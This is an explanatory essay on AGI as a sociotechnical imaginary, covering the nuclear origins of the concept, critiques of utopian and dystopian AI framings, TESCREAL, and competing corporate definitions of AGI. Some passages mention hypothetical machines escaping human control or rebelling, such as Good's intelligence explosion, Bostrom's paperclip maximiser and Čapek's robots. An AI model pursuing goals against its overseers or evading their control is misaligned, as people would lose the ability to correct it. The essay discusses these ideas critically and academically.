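# Artificial general intelligence as a sociotechnical imaginary, and the critique of utopian and dystopian AI futures

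## What is a sociotechnical imaginary, and what do critics say about AGI?

A sociotechnical imaginary is a shared vision of a good future that institutions back and that people expect to reach through science and technology. The term comes from science and technology studies (STS), which studies how technical work and social life shape one another. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system that would match people across most cognitive tasks. Some scholars now describe AGI as a sociotechnical imaginary, and most of them mean it as a criticism. These critics argue that people who promise AGI will bring abundance and people who warn it may cause human extinction start from the same premises. They say both groups make AI companies seem important and draw attention away from the damage AI systems already do and from decisions that governments and voters could still make.

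That argument contains several claims, and a reader can accept some and reject others. Judging them takes a fairly exact idea of what an imaginary is, which is easiest to get from the case that gave rise to the term.

### One technology in two countries

Jasanoff and Kim (2009), in *Containing the Atom*, introduced the concept of a sociotechnical imaginary to explain why the United States and South Korea had governed nuclear power so differently. They wrote that STS researchers had paid little attention to how people and institutions outside science promote and receive new technology, and so had a limited account of how science relates to political power. Both countries had long linked nuclear power with nationhood, but in very different ways.

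In the United States, nuclear weapons came before nuclear power. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations on 8 December 1953, President Eisenhower offered a peaceful use of the atom to set against Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society, which Jasanoff founded, describes the speech as an American attempt to project a more positive imaginary of nuclear energy. Fear persisted, however, and the American state presented itself as the responsible regulator of a technology that might run out of control and needed "containment". The notes to *Containing the Atom* describe a disposal site for military nuclear waste in New Mexico, where the Department of Energy had to concede that engineered containment remains vulnerable and took care to design permanent markers that would deter people from digging there by accident.

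South Korea's leaders imagined "atoms for development", and the state imported nuclear technology as part of a programme of national growth. President Park Chung Hee's authoritarian constitution of 1972 included a new article that called for developing the economy, and for developing science and technology to that end. In 1975, in keeping with this outlook, South Korea limited liability for a nuclear accident to 3 billion won, or about $6.2 million. The government raised the limit to 50 billion won in 2001, which was still far below the American total of $10 billion, according to *Containing the Atom*.

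According to Jasanoff and Kim, these two imaginaries supported very different responses to the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl and to the spread of the anti-nuclear movement. In several episodes, the South Korean state treated opposition as an anxiety to calm or a loss to compensate. When the safety of two planned reactors became a public issue in the late 1980s, the science ministry invited experts from the International Atomic Energy Agency to reassure people with an independent review. In 1992 another ministry set up a foundation to ease public concern about nuclear facilities. The government later promised a $300 million subsidy and $8.5 million a year in fees to the region that would host a waste repository.

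Buan, in the rural southwest, was one town that resisted such a repository. *A Site of Bounded Imaginaries* compares what nuclear experts, environmental activists and local residents said about the dispute there between 2003 and 2005, and concludes that the residents' visions of a good life stayed at the margins of nuclear policy. Critics of AGI similarly say that once a vision has become national policy, people who want something else have trouble being heard at all.

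The nuclear comparison shows that the physics of reactors did not dictate a single policy. It is weaker evidence that the imaginaries caused the two countries' policies to differ, because the countries also differed in wealth, form of government and relation to the bomb. STS scholars mostly accept this. The Program on Science, Technology and Society at Harvard notes in *Methodological Pointers* that interpretive comparison does not necessarily try to establish causal connections that hold across cases. A critic who says that the AGI imaginary has changed a law or moved a budget therefore needs documents, dates or experiments as well as the concept.

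### The definition, phrase by phrase

The concept originally applied to nations. Carrigan's *The voyages of concepts* quotes the 2009 definition, in which imaginaries are "collectively imagined forms of social life and social order" reflected in the design and completion of "nation-specific" scientific and technological projects. In *Dreamscapes of Modernity* (2015), which she edited with Kim, Jasanoff redefined them as "collectively held, institutionally stabilised, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures". These visions are animated by shared ideas of a social life and social order that people believe can be attained through advances in science and technology and will support such advances. In *Shaping the future*, a 2025 review of 306 articles that use the concept, Hendriks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne count its extension beyond nation-states as one of the two main advances of the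 2015 version. Corporations, social movements and professional societies can now hold imaginaries too. Without this change, the concept would fit AGI poorly, since companies have done much of the imagining.

An imaginary has to be "collectively held." *Frequently Asked Questions about Sociotechnical Imaginaries*, from Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society, says that an individual's vision becomes an imaginary only if other people come to share it and start working to make it real. *Sociotechnical Imaginaries and Science and Technology Policy*, an early research proposal by Jasanoff, Kim and Sperling, describes a vision that was shared by the public in South Korea. After Hwang Woo-Suk, a celebrated South Korean cloning researcher, was exposed for fabricating results, a poll found that nearly 70 percent of South Koreans still wanted to give his team a second chance if it had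 the "indigenous technology" to produce early-stage embryos by cloning. The proposal suggests that many Koreans saw the affair in light of their hope for a national industry.

"Institutionally stabilised" means that organisations have built the vision into laws, budgets, agencies and routines, so that it can outlast the people who first put it forward. Park's constitutional article is a clear example. Visions become stable gradually, and not in every area. Hendriks and colleagues discuss Christiansen and Carton's study of technologies in Sweden for removing carbon dioxide from the air. The vision had strong support from technical experts and some policymakers but little resonance in wider society, and Christiansen and Carton regard it as still emerging.

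"Publicly performed" means that people act out a future through speeches, demonstration projects, exhibitions, pilot schemes, and budgetary and legal rituals. Eisenhower's address was a performance in this sense. So were the repeated laboratory trials of digital border controls in Europe that Trautmansdorff and Felt studied. Hendriks and colleagues cite their study to show how experiments and pilot projects gradually made one vision of the border look settled. Trautmansdorff and Felt also found that the system, clean in the laboratory, became messy and contested once officials installed it.

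The word "desirable" brings values into the definition, so an imaginary includes a view of what a good society is, who belongs to it and who should benefit. The word also makes the concept harder to apply to AGI, because much talk about AGI concerns a future that nobody desires.

Scholars fit feared futures into the concept in two ways. The first comes from the 2015 book, which adds the bracketed phrase "or of resistance against the undesirable" in a passage quoted by Rudek (2021) in *Capturing the invisible. Sociotechnical imaginaries of energy. The critical overview*. The second treats frightening stories as material from which a society builds its imaginaries. *Methodological Pointers* takes this approach, citing *Frankenstein*, which became a standard emblem of technology out of control, and the film *Godzilla*, which helped to define postwar ideas of nuclear catastrophe. The American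 nuclear case combines the two. The feared future (a runaway atom) gave the desired one (a state that keeps the atom contained) its purpose. By the same reasoning, a warning of extinction belongs to an imaginary when it comes with a picture of the order that would prevent the disaster, such as one in which a few careful laboratories and a watchful government manage AGI for everyone else. A warning with no such picture fits the definition poorly, and calling it an imaginary stretches the bracketed phrase too far.

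Carrigan, a sociologist, objects more generally that a vision can be widely shared but weakly institutionalised, or the reverse. The parts of the definition must therefore vary independently, and two things that scholars call imaginaries may have little in common. He also doubts that "communal" adoption explains anything, since scholars may call a vision communal simply because it has spread. Rudek similarly complains that the definition leaves open why and how people come to hold an imaginary collectively. For AGI, it is therefore more useful to ask how widely people share the vision and which institutions have adopted it than to ask whether it counts as an imaginary.

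### What an imaginary is not

According to Jasanoff and colleagues, sociotechnical imaginaries both describe attainable futures and prescribe which ones ought to be attained. A forecast only states what will happen, perhaps with a date and a probability, and events can prove it wrong. The same text often contains both a forecast and an imaginary. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil filled *The Age of Spiritual Machines* with predictions, yet *A Brief History of a Short Hype* treats him as an advocate of change and a "visioneer", someone who uses a vision to influence the present. That description leaves open whether his predicted dates were accurate.

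Hype is narrower than an imaginary and usually shorter-lived. In a hype cycle, expectations about a particular technology rise, then give way to disappointment and sometimes a more modest recovery. Sociologists study how such expectations attract attention, justify investment and bring partners together. Hendriks and colleagues illustrate the difference with "Industry 4.0", the German programme for digital manufacturing. Industry associations raised expectations by telling firms what they could gain from particular systems, and these expectations were part of a larger imaginary of Germany's industrial future and social progress. AGI can be both hype and an imaginary. A fall in AI share prices would end a period of hype, but not necessarily the belief that history is heading towards machines with general intelligence.

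An ideology is a body of belief about how society works and should work. Unlike a sociotechnical imaginary, it need not include any technology or particular future. In *The Sociotechnical Imaginaries Project*, Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society describes imaginaries as less explicit and less goal-directed than a policy agenda, more focused on the future than a grand historical narrative, and often associated with active uses of state power.

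For AGI, the most important distinction is between an imaginary and a vanguard vision. Stephen Hilgartner, another STS scholar, introduced the second term for a vision of the future that a small group close to a technology puts forward before the wider society has taken it up. Such a vision may grow into an imaginary, but Hendriks and colleagues stress that this is neither automatic nor linear. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) uses both terms in a study of essays by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, and argues that the two companies construct sociotechnical imaginaries. This is easy to accept for the companies themselves, since a corporation can hold its own imaginary under the 2015 definition. Company essays cannot settle whether whole societies hold one, because that depends on what legislatures, public agencies and ordinary people have adopted.

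Critics also often refer to performativity, the power of a statement about the future to help bring that future about. If enough investors believe that a technology is coming, they pay for laboratories, engineers join them, and the technology becomes more likely. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) describes the $10 billion partnership that Microsoft announced with OpenAI in January 2023 as partly aimed at providing money and infrastructure to achieve AGI. This may be an example of performativity, but Microsoft also had ordinary commercial reasons to want OpenAI's products, and it is hard to say how much of the money was due to the vision of AGI. Predictions can also fail despite their influence. A company can raise a lot of money by promising AGI and fail to build it, and a warning can prompt precautions that keep it from coming true.

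Technological determinism is the belief that technology develops by its own logic and that society can only adapt. Critics hear it in phrases such as "AGI is coming". The nuclear comparison counts against the strong form of this belief, since two governments treated the same technology so differently. A weaker position is that rivalry between companies and states makes AGI hard to stop, although a treaty or a law could stop it. This is a claim about incentives, and its truth does not depend on technology having a logic of its own.

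### The critique as separate claims

Definitions of AGI differ in ways that affect the debate. Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that greatly exceeds people in nearly all cognitive work. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* quotes an early and extravagant version of this idea, Kurzweil's 2005 prediction that the machine intelligence created in 2045 would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he wrote. Existential risk means a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

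Critics use "booster" for someone who promises great benefits from advanced AI and wants people to build it quickly. Boosters who reject regulation for that reason are often known as accelerationists. Opponents use "doomer" for someone who warns that advanced AI may kill or permanently disempower humanity. Few people choose either label for themselves, and "doomer" in particular suggests that a person who gives a reasoned estimate of danger is merely gloomy.

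With these terms in place, the critique comes apart into five claims.

1. AGI is a sociotechnical imaginary. This is a claim about how widely people share the vision and how deeply institutions have absorbed it. Laws, budgets, company charters and surveys of opinion all bear on it.
2. Boosters and doomers accept the same premises about AGI and so jointly narrow the debate. This is the shared-framing claim, and it has two halves. Close reading can show common premises, such as the belief that AGI is near and will transform everything. Showing that the debate has narrowed as a result takes evidence about what other people then stopped discussing.
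3. Attention to existential risk reduces attention to present harms, or action on them. Present harms include biased decisions, exploited labour, surveillance and the local costs of data centres. This distraction claim is the most directly testable of the five, because researchers can measure what people worry about before and after they read a warning, and can count what newspapers and legislatures take up.
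4. Talk of AGI hides institutional choices. Critics say that it makes questions such as who owns the systems, who may refuse them and what else the money could buy look as if someone had already answered them. The evidence to look for is in the options that policymakers considered and the ones that they never raised.
5. The framing serves those who build AI. In its modest form the claim is that companies gain money, authority or lenient rules when people see them as the makers of AGI. The stronger form adds intent. Correa da Silva (2025), in *Ethics through the Facets of Artificial Intelligence*, writes of a "purposeful distortion of the reality about AI" by an oligopoly of organisations that profit from heavy use of computing power, and supports the charge with references to earlier work. Evidence that companies benefit does not show that they set out to deceive, since people often sincerely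 believe things that happen to suit them.

Some of the claims could be true even if others are false. Companies might profit from talk of extinction even if it makes nobody less worried about surveillance. Boosters and doomers might agree on everything about how powerful AGI would be and still disagree about whether anyone should build it, which is an important disagreement for policy.

None of the five says that AGI is impossible or that warnings about it are mistaken. Calling something an imaginary describes how people hold a vision and what they do with it, and a vision can be widely held, useful to powerful people and also correct. American officials imagined nuclear power as a dangerous technology that needed containment, and the accident at Three Mile Island showed that the danger was real. A vision can also come true and still deserve scrutiny. South Korea got the reactors its leaders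 had imagined, but the people of Buan still had reason to ask who had decided that the waste should go to them.

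## Where did the idea of AGI come from, and does it name one thing?

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" dates from 1997, but long before that, writers imagined machines that could do all human work, and many of them imagined both great benefit and great danger. Some critics trace the goal of building AGI to a group of ideologies with roots in eugenics. Others point out that people now use the term to mean quite different things, so two companies can both promise AGI and have different machines in mind.

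### Promise and threat from R.U.R. to OpenAI

In Homer's *Iliad*, the god Hephaestus has golden attendants who think, speak and serve him faithfully. Greek legend also credits him with making Talos, a bronze giant that patrolled the shores of Crete and threw boulders at invaders. *The automaton chronicles* (Cave and Dihal, 2018) describes Talos as the first "killer robot".

The Czech writer Karel Čapek introduced the word "robot" in his 1920 play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*. The manager of a robot factory expects his products to make goods so cheap that poverty disappears and nobody has to work. The robots then rebel and kill every human being but one. Both the promise and the threat come from the robots' ability to do all human work, which also lets them manage without humans. The Royal Society noted in *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* that films and series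 such as *Terminator* and *Westworld* have retold the rebellion.

In a 1965 essay, I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War, defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than its makers could. The better machine could then design a still better one, and human intelligence would fall far behind in what Good called an "intelligence explosion". People would never need to invent anything else, he wrote, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

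Good opened the essay by claiming that human survival depended on building such a machine early, so he was urging haste even as he set the condition that the machine be docile. According to the writer James Barrat, Good changed his mind late in life and suspected that "survival" should have read "extinction". *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) traces today's fear of machines that wipe out humanity to Good's hypothesis, and argues that fiction shapes what people expect of AI. Good's essay, however, was an argument whose steps a reader can test, and the most doubtful step is the assumption that the next machine never becomes too hard for the current one to design.

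Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, predicted in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. He called this turning point the "singularity". Ray Kurzweil later used the term for a future he looked forward to. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sums up several decades of changing opinion in slogans, from "AI is impossible" (Dreyfus in 1972) to "AI will solve all problems" (Kurzweil in 1999) and "AI may kill us all" (Bostrom in 2014). It asks how much of the debate concerns an imagined technology rather than AI itself. Several of the people involved were hopeful and fearful at the same time, although the slogans suggest that hope gave way to fear.

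The term "AGI" has two separate origins, one in writing about the dangers of future technologies and the other in an effort to promote a field of research. Mark Gubrud used it in a 1997 article about future technologies and their risks. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) reprints his definition, which covers systems that could replace human brains in tasks from running a mine or a factory to planning a battle. In 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin needed a title for a book on AI with broad abilities at or above the human level, and Shane Legg, a former colleague of Goertzel's, suggested the same term. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) quotes Goertzel's account that the term spread through a series of AGI conferences and that he heard of Gubrud's article only some years later.

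The same people continued to express both hope and fear about advanced AI. Legg co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2010, and a year later he called advanced AI his number one risk for the century. Eliezer Yudkowsky helped set up the Singularity Institute in 2000 to bring about superhuman AI, and later became one of the best-known advocates of stopping it.

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, gave the warning its most influential form in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, so a very capable machine need not have any goal that people would consider worthwhile. His best-known example, from a 2003 paper, is a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. In the same paper he wrote that a superintelligence could help to end disease and poverty. Stephen Hawking and three other scientists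 expressed both the hope and the warning in a 2014 newspaper article. The Royal Society quotes their remark that creating AI "would be the biggest event in human history" as an example of grand hopes, but the scientists added in the next sentence that it might also be the last unless people learned to avoid the risks.

OpenAI also began by pairing promise with danger. Announcing the company in December 2015, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that it was "hard to fathom" how much human-level AI could benefit society, and "equally hard to imagine" how much it could damage society if people built or used it incorrectly. They concluded that when such AI came within reach, the world would need a leading research institution that could put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests. The danger was thus a reason for OpenAI to exist, and because the warning came with a remedy, it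 fits the definition of a sociotechnical imaginary fairly well. The announcement is good evidence of how the founders presented the company, but it cannot show whether the promise or the danger persuaded its funders.

### Cave and Dihal on hopes and fears

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who study stories about AI at the University of Cambridge, surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction for *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019). They sorted what they found into four hopes, each with a parallel fear. People hope to live much longer, but fear losing their identity in the process. They hope for a life free of work, but fear becoming redundant. They hope machines will satisfy their desires, but fear that people will then have no use for one another. They hope AI will give them power over others, but fear it will turn against them.

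In this scheme, a hope turns into the matching fear when people lose control. For example, the hope that servants will give their owners leisure becomes the fear of an uprising if the servants stop obeying. A researcher at one of the workshops behind the Royal Society's account found a similar pattern in a dataset of more than 100,000 film subtitles, where control and its loss recurred in films about AI.

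Dihal explained in a lecture why the pairing is so hard to avoid. People's hopes for AI require machines with humanlike qualities. A machine that can care for a child or command an army has to handle situations nobody planned for, which takes a degree of independence. The qualities it needs to fulfil people's hopes would also let it choose not to.

The symmetry comes partly from the method, since Cave and Dihal chose the categories and paired them. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025) reports a less tidy result from a survey of 330 people, representative of the United States population by age, sex, ethnicity and political views. It groups their answers into themes, some of which form matching pairs of fears and hopes: fewer jobs (144 mentions) and more jobs (22), a decline in inventive thinking (42) and better creative thinking (18), and weaker social ties (11) and stronger ones (15).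 Neither immortality nor power over others appears among the hopes, although a theme needed only ten participants to qualify. The most common hope was for better social services such as medical care (74). Loss of control was a fairly common fear (49), but irresponsible use by countries or businesses (66) and misinformation (55) were mentioned more often.

Scholars of AI tend to think extremes dominate public stories about AI. Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 of them in the summer of 2020 for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022). The scholars described a split between stories of threat and a "myopic solutionism" in which AI solves the world's problems. Chubb and her co-authors note that they studied experts' beliefs about the stories, not the stories themselves.

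Cave and Dihal's analysis supports one half of the shared-framing claim, that hope and fear about AGI rest on the same premise about what the machine could do, and did so long before any company had a product to sell. Sharing a premise does not make either the hope or the fear unrealistic.

### The TESCREAL argument

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres give a more specific and more damaging account of where the goal of AGI came from. They set it out in full in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Gebru and Torres, 2024), published in the journal *First Monday*. According to the magazine Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, they coined the acronym TESCREAL while Torres was editing a series on eugenics for the magazine.

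The letters in TESCREAL stand for seven overlapping movements. Transhumanists want people to use technology to enhance themselves, for example by living indefinitely. Extropians want to settle space and create new kinds of "posthuman" mind. Singularitarians expect people to create a superhuman intelligence fairly soon. Modern cosmists also want to expand into space and merge with technology. Rationalism here means a community that Yudkowsky founded, whose members try to reason better. Effective altruists try to use evidence to do as much good as possible, and longtermists hold that influencing the far future is a moral priority.

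Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind much of the pursuit of AGI are rooted in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. Part of their evidence is the shared history of eugenics and transhumanism. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of the British Eugenics Society in 1959. Gebru and Torres regard transhumanism as part of a "second wave" of eugenics, which aimed to improve the human stock by enhancing people through technology instead of controlling who had children. They also connect founders, funders and researchers of AGI companies with the seven movements, and quote prominent members on race and intelligence, including a racist email that Bostrom sent to an Extropian mailing list in the 1990s and apologised for in 2023.

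From this they conclude that racism, ableism and other discriminatory attitudes remain widespread in the movement to build AGI. They say the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while their makers use the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to evade accountability. In a digest of the paper for general readers, Globaia adds that many people who work on AI know nothing of these ideologies, and that the claim is about the ideas driving the race to build AGI.

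An obvious objection is that the argument commits the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging an idea by its origin. Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" and also pioneered the statistics of correlation, and nobody rejects correlation because of his eugenics. Gebru and Torres can answer that they are describing attitudes that persist, and that the ancestry helps to explain them. That meets the objection, but quotations from well-known figures can't show that these attitudes are widespread among the thousands of people who now build AI. Showing that would take a survey of those people or a study of their decisions.

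Other critics object to grouping these movements together. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* questions whether the label is informative, and treats cosmism as a near-synonym of Extropianism, which would mean two of the seven letters stand for much the same thing. The groups also disagree about what to do. Kurzweil looks forward to the singularity, while Yudkowsky wants a worldwide halt to the work that might bring it about, and many effective altruists spend their money on malaria nets. Because the label covers both people who want to build AGI and people who want to ban it, it cannot by itself explain why anyone is building it.

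The history is also open to dispute. Globaia's digest dates the word "transhumanism" to 1957 but the movement to the late 1980s, which leaves a gap of about thirty years in the line of descent. The goal also predates the bundle. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave AI its name, already hoped to make machines simulate every feature of intelligence, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues trace the pursuit of human-level AI to the workshop's proposal. The later movements may still have revived that ambition when most researchers had turned to narrower problems. Legg, Goertzel and Yudkowsky all moved in these circles, and the case for influence through people and money is stronger than the case for descent from Huxley.

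Gebru and Torres also argue that nobody can properly test a system advertised as able to do anything in any environment. Engineers test a product under the conditions in which people will use it, and nobody can say what the standard conditions are for such a system. They recommend that researchers build systems for defined tasks instead. This argument does not depend on the paper's claims about eugenics.

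### What different people mean by AGI

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Sam Altman, its chief executive, set a lower standard in a 2022 interview by comparing AGI to a "median human" you could hire as a co-worker. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, avoids the term because he finds it imprecise and loaded with science fiction. In a 2024 essay, he instead described "powerful AI", a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks on anything a person could do through a computer, and runs in millions of copies.

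Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who later joined Microsoft, proposed a test in which an AI system has to turn $100,000 into $1 million over several months. He meant it for a halfway stage that he calls "artificial capable intelligence", though people often cite it as a definition of AGI. He reserves "AGI" for a system that performs all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans.

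For almost seven years, the meaning of the term also had legal consequences. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Under the agreement, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the clause's later versions. According to documents reported in December 2024, the two companies had agreed in 2023 that AGI would exist only when OpenAI had systems that could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. In October 2025 they added that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.

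The clause seems to have ended on 27 April 2026. OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft's licence would run through 2032 and no longer be exclusive, and that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement does not mention AGI, but Willison infers from the wording about progress that the clause has ended, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports the same. OpenAI attributed the new terms to the partners' wish for flexibility and certainty. In the language of sociotechnical imaginaries, the contract had given a vision of the future an institutional form, and the companies have now removed that vision from at least this part of their business.

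Whether a system counts as AGI can depend on the definition. Suppose a company sells a program that can do any office job that can be done remotely, about as well as an average employee. The program has no body and, for now, loses money.

| Definition | Is the imagined program AGI? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | No. It matches people at office work but does not outperform them. |
| Altman's "median human" | Yes. |
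| Amodei's "powerful AI" | No. It is far below a Nobel Prize winner. |
| Suleyman's money test | Probably not. Few average employees could pass it. |
| The profit test reported in 2024 | Only if it could earn about $100 billion. |

Under the profit test, the program could become AGI without any change to its code, if the company sold enough of it at a high enough price. A much weaker system could also qualify by selling well. In 2010, Steve Wozniak, a founder of Apple, proposed testing whether a machine could enter an average American home and make a cup of coffee. A program with no body would fail that test.

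Researchers have disagreed about real systems in the same way. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig wrote that the large language models of the time had already achieved "the most important parts of AGI", though they acknowledged that the models were bad at arithmetic and at keeping to the facts. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, considers reliable reasoning a necessary part of AGI. The two sides could reach opposite verdicts from the same test results because they disagreed about which abilities counted. The models have since improved greatly, but better scores cannot settle that disagreement.

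### The value choices inside a definition

*Unsocial Intelligence*, by Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, argues that every definition of AGI contains choices about what is worth wanting, and that people often present these as technical choices. The argument starts from the idea that intelligence is what philosophers call a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates. For example, calling someone healthy reports facts about their body and also says that it is in a good state. Calling behaviour intelligent likewise describes it and approves of it, so anyone who defines intelligence has to decide which abilities deserve approval.

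Defining AGI by economic value, as OpenAI does, ranks paid work above everything else people do. Leaving out physical tasks ranks mental work above manual work, and may also influence which systems companies build. Most definitions and tests apply to one system working alone, although much of what people achieve comes from groups. Bostrom, however, compares machine intelligence with both individuals and the combined abilities of all humanity.

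How we define intelligence bears directly on the fear of machines that refuse to obey. Legg and Marcus Hutter define it as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. On this view, a machine like Bostrom's paperclip maker can be extremely intelligent and have a worthless goal. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest that intelligence could also include judging which goals are worth pursuing. A machine that judged goals might question its instructions. Whether anyone should want such a machine depends on values, not on a formal definition of intelligence.

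Blili-Hamelin and his co-authors find value judgements even in a scheme meant to be neutral. In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed "Levels of AGI", modelled on the levels engineers use for self-driving cars, to give researchers a common language. They leave out physical tasks, prefer what they can measure, and insist that unpaid work can be valuable. They also reject Suleyman's money test because it could bring risks of misaligned behaviour. These may all be good decisions, but each depends on a view of what is important. Blili-Hamelin and his co-authors add that the car industry's levels were less neutral than they looked, since critics found that they promoted a single future for transport, led by experts and centred on automation.

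OpenAI's charter defines AGI partly by "economically valuable" work, which Blili-Hamelin and his co-authors call perhaps the most explicit case of a value choice in a definition. They don't consider such choices a flaw, but they object that the people who make them mostly build the systems, while those the systems are likely to harm have little say. They doubt that openness alone would correct this, because most people lack the technical knowledge to work out how a different definition would affect them.

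Their argument is limited because, although choosing a definition of AGI involves values, whether a system meets the chosen definition is a question of fact. A machine that could do most paid work better than people would have enormous effects whether or not "AGI" was a good name for it.

### Should AGI be the goal of AI research?

In 2025, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, a larger group that overlaps with the first, went further and argued that researchers should stop treating AGI as their guiding goal. They describe six "traps" that make it hard to choose research goals well, and claim that talk of AGI worsens all of them.

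One trap is an illusion of consensus, in which people use the same word and assume they want the same thing. Vague concepts also encourage bad science, because almost any result can count as progress towards "understanding" or a "world model" if nobody has specified what these would be. Researchers may treat a goal as purely technical when it has political content, or adopt it because of money and luck. High scores on popular tests, for instance, bring funding and prestige even when they are poor evidence of how a system performs in use. Researchers build up what the paper calls "generality debt" when they promise a system for every purpose and put off deciding what it is for. Finally, a goal that only a few rich companies can pursue excludes other disciplines and most of the public.

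Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also argue that however carefully researchers define AGI, the words "general" and "intelligence" have so much cultural meaning that interested parties can attach hopes of utopia or fears of dystopia to them to support "their calls for more power and resources".

The paper shows convincingly that the six problems exist. Its evidence that aiming at AGI makes them worse is weaker, since it consists mainly of examples and does not compare research that aims at AGI with research that does not. Some of the examples count against the claim. As an example of exclusion, the paper cites image-recognition products from large companies that labelled Black people as gorillas. Those products had a narrow and well-defined task, so having a specific goal did not prevent the exclusion. Chasing test scores is also common in research that has nothing to do with AGI.

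Blili-Hamelin and colleagues consider the objection that AGI would be a good goal if it were better defined. They accept that the "Levels of AGI" scheme avoids some of the traps, and they cannot rule out further improvements. But they answer that the usual reason for adopting AGI as a goal is a desire for one unifying vision for the field, and they would prefer many specific goals.

A stronger reply is that a goal can be vague and still be useful. Medicine has never had an agreed definition of health. Doctors dispute whether it means the absence of disease or something closer to well-being, and whether deafness or old age counts as a loss of it. Medical research has still made great progress, because the general aim leads to specific ones that researchers can test, such as preventing measles or lowering blood pressure. Supporters of AGI can say that their goal works the same way, and has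 led researchers to build systems that handle many tasks when they might have settled for a separate system for each. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues partly concede the principle when they write that disagreement over the meaning of privacy is desirable, because it lets the concept adapt to new circumstances. If the field must have a unifying goal, they would accept "supporting and benefiting human beings", which is at least as vague as AGI.

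Vagueness is therefore not a sufficient objection, but the comparison with medicine suggests a better one. Patients want health for its own sake, and they can usually tell a doctor when a treatment has made things worse. AGI, by contrast, is a means to other things, and a laboratory could build it without making anyone better off. OpenAI's charter defines AGI and acknowledges this by adding that AGI should benefit "all of humanity", but it does not say who would judge whether humanity had benefited.

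## How do company leaders' accounts of the future win authority and money?

In the autumn of 2024, the heads of the two best-known companies trying to build AGI each published an essay on what it would do for humanity. Sam Altman of OpenAI posted *The Intelligence Age* (2024) on his blog on 23 September. He predicted that within a couple of decades people would do things their grandparents would have taken for magic. In October, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *Machines of Loving Grace*, which describes how AI might defeat most diseases, double the human lifespan and help poor countries catch up with rich ones. Neither man announced a product, but critics think such essays help a company speak about the future on everyone's behalf and raise the money to build it.

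### Four rhetorical operations in two essays

Barkett compared the two essays using critical discourse analysis, a close reading of how an author's wording and omissions support someone's authority. He found the same four rhetorical operations in both.

Barkett uses the term self-exemption for when an author disowns the role of prophet and then takes it on. Amodei begins by saying that he usually avoids talking about the benefits of AI, partly because he dislikes hearing AI leaders talk "like a prophet leading their people to salvation". He then predicts that AI could cure or prevent most of the diseases that people now die of. Barkett quotes the admission in Altman's essay that the Intelligence Age "will not be an entirely positive story".

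The example from Amodei is convincing, although Barkett misquotes him slightly. Amodei warned against viewing technological goals in "essentially religious terms", and Barkett quotes this as "quasi-religious". The example from Altman is weaker because Altman was admitting that AI has risks, not denying that he is a prophet. Barkett also writes that both essays open with self-exemption, but Altman's opens with the remark about grandparents.

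Teleological naturalisation means presenting human decisions as steps towards an end that history was going to reach anyway. Altman described history as moving from the Stone Age through the Agricultural and Industrial Ages to an Intelligence Age, and wrote that the path there is "paved with compute, energy, and human will". Barkett points out that a path leads to a place that already exists, so the phrase makes AGI sound like a destination rather than something that particular companies have chosen to build. Amodei wrote that the rule of law and democracy are "where humanity was already headed", and that AI could get people there sooner.

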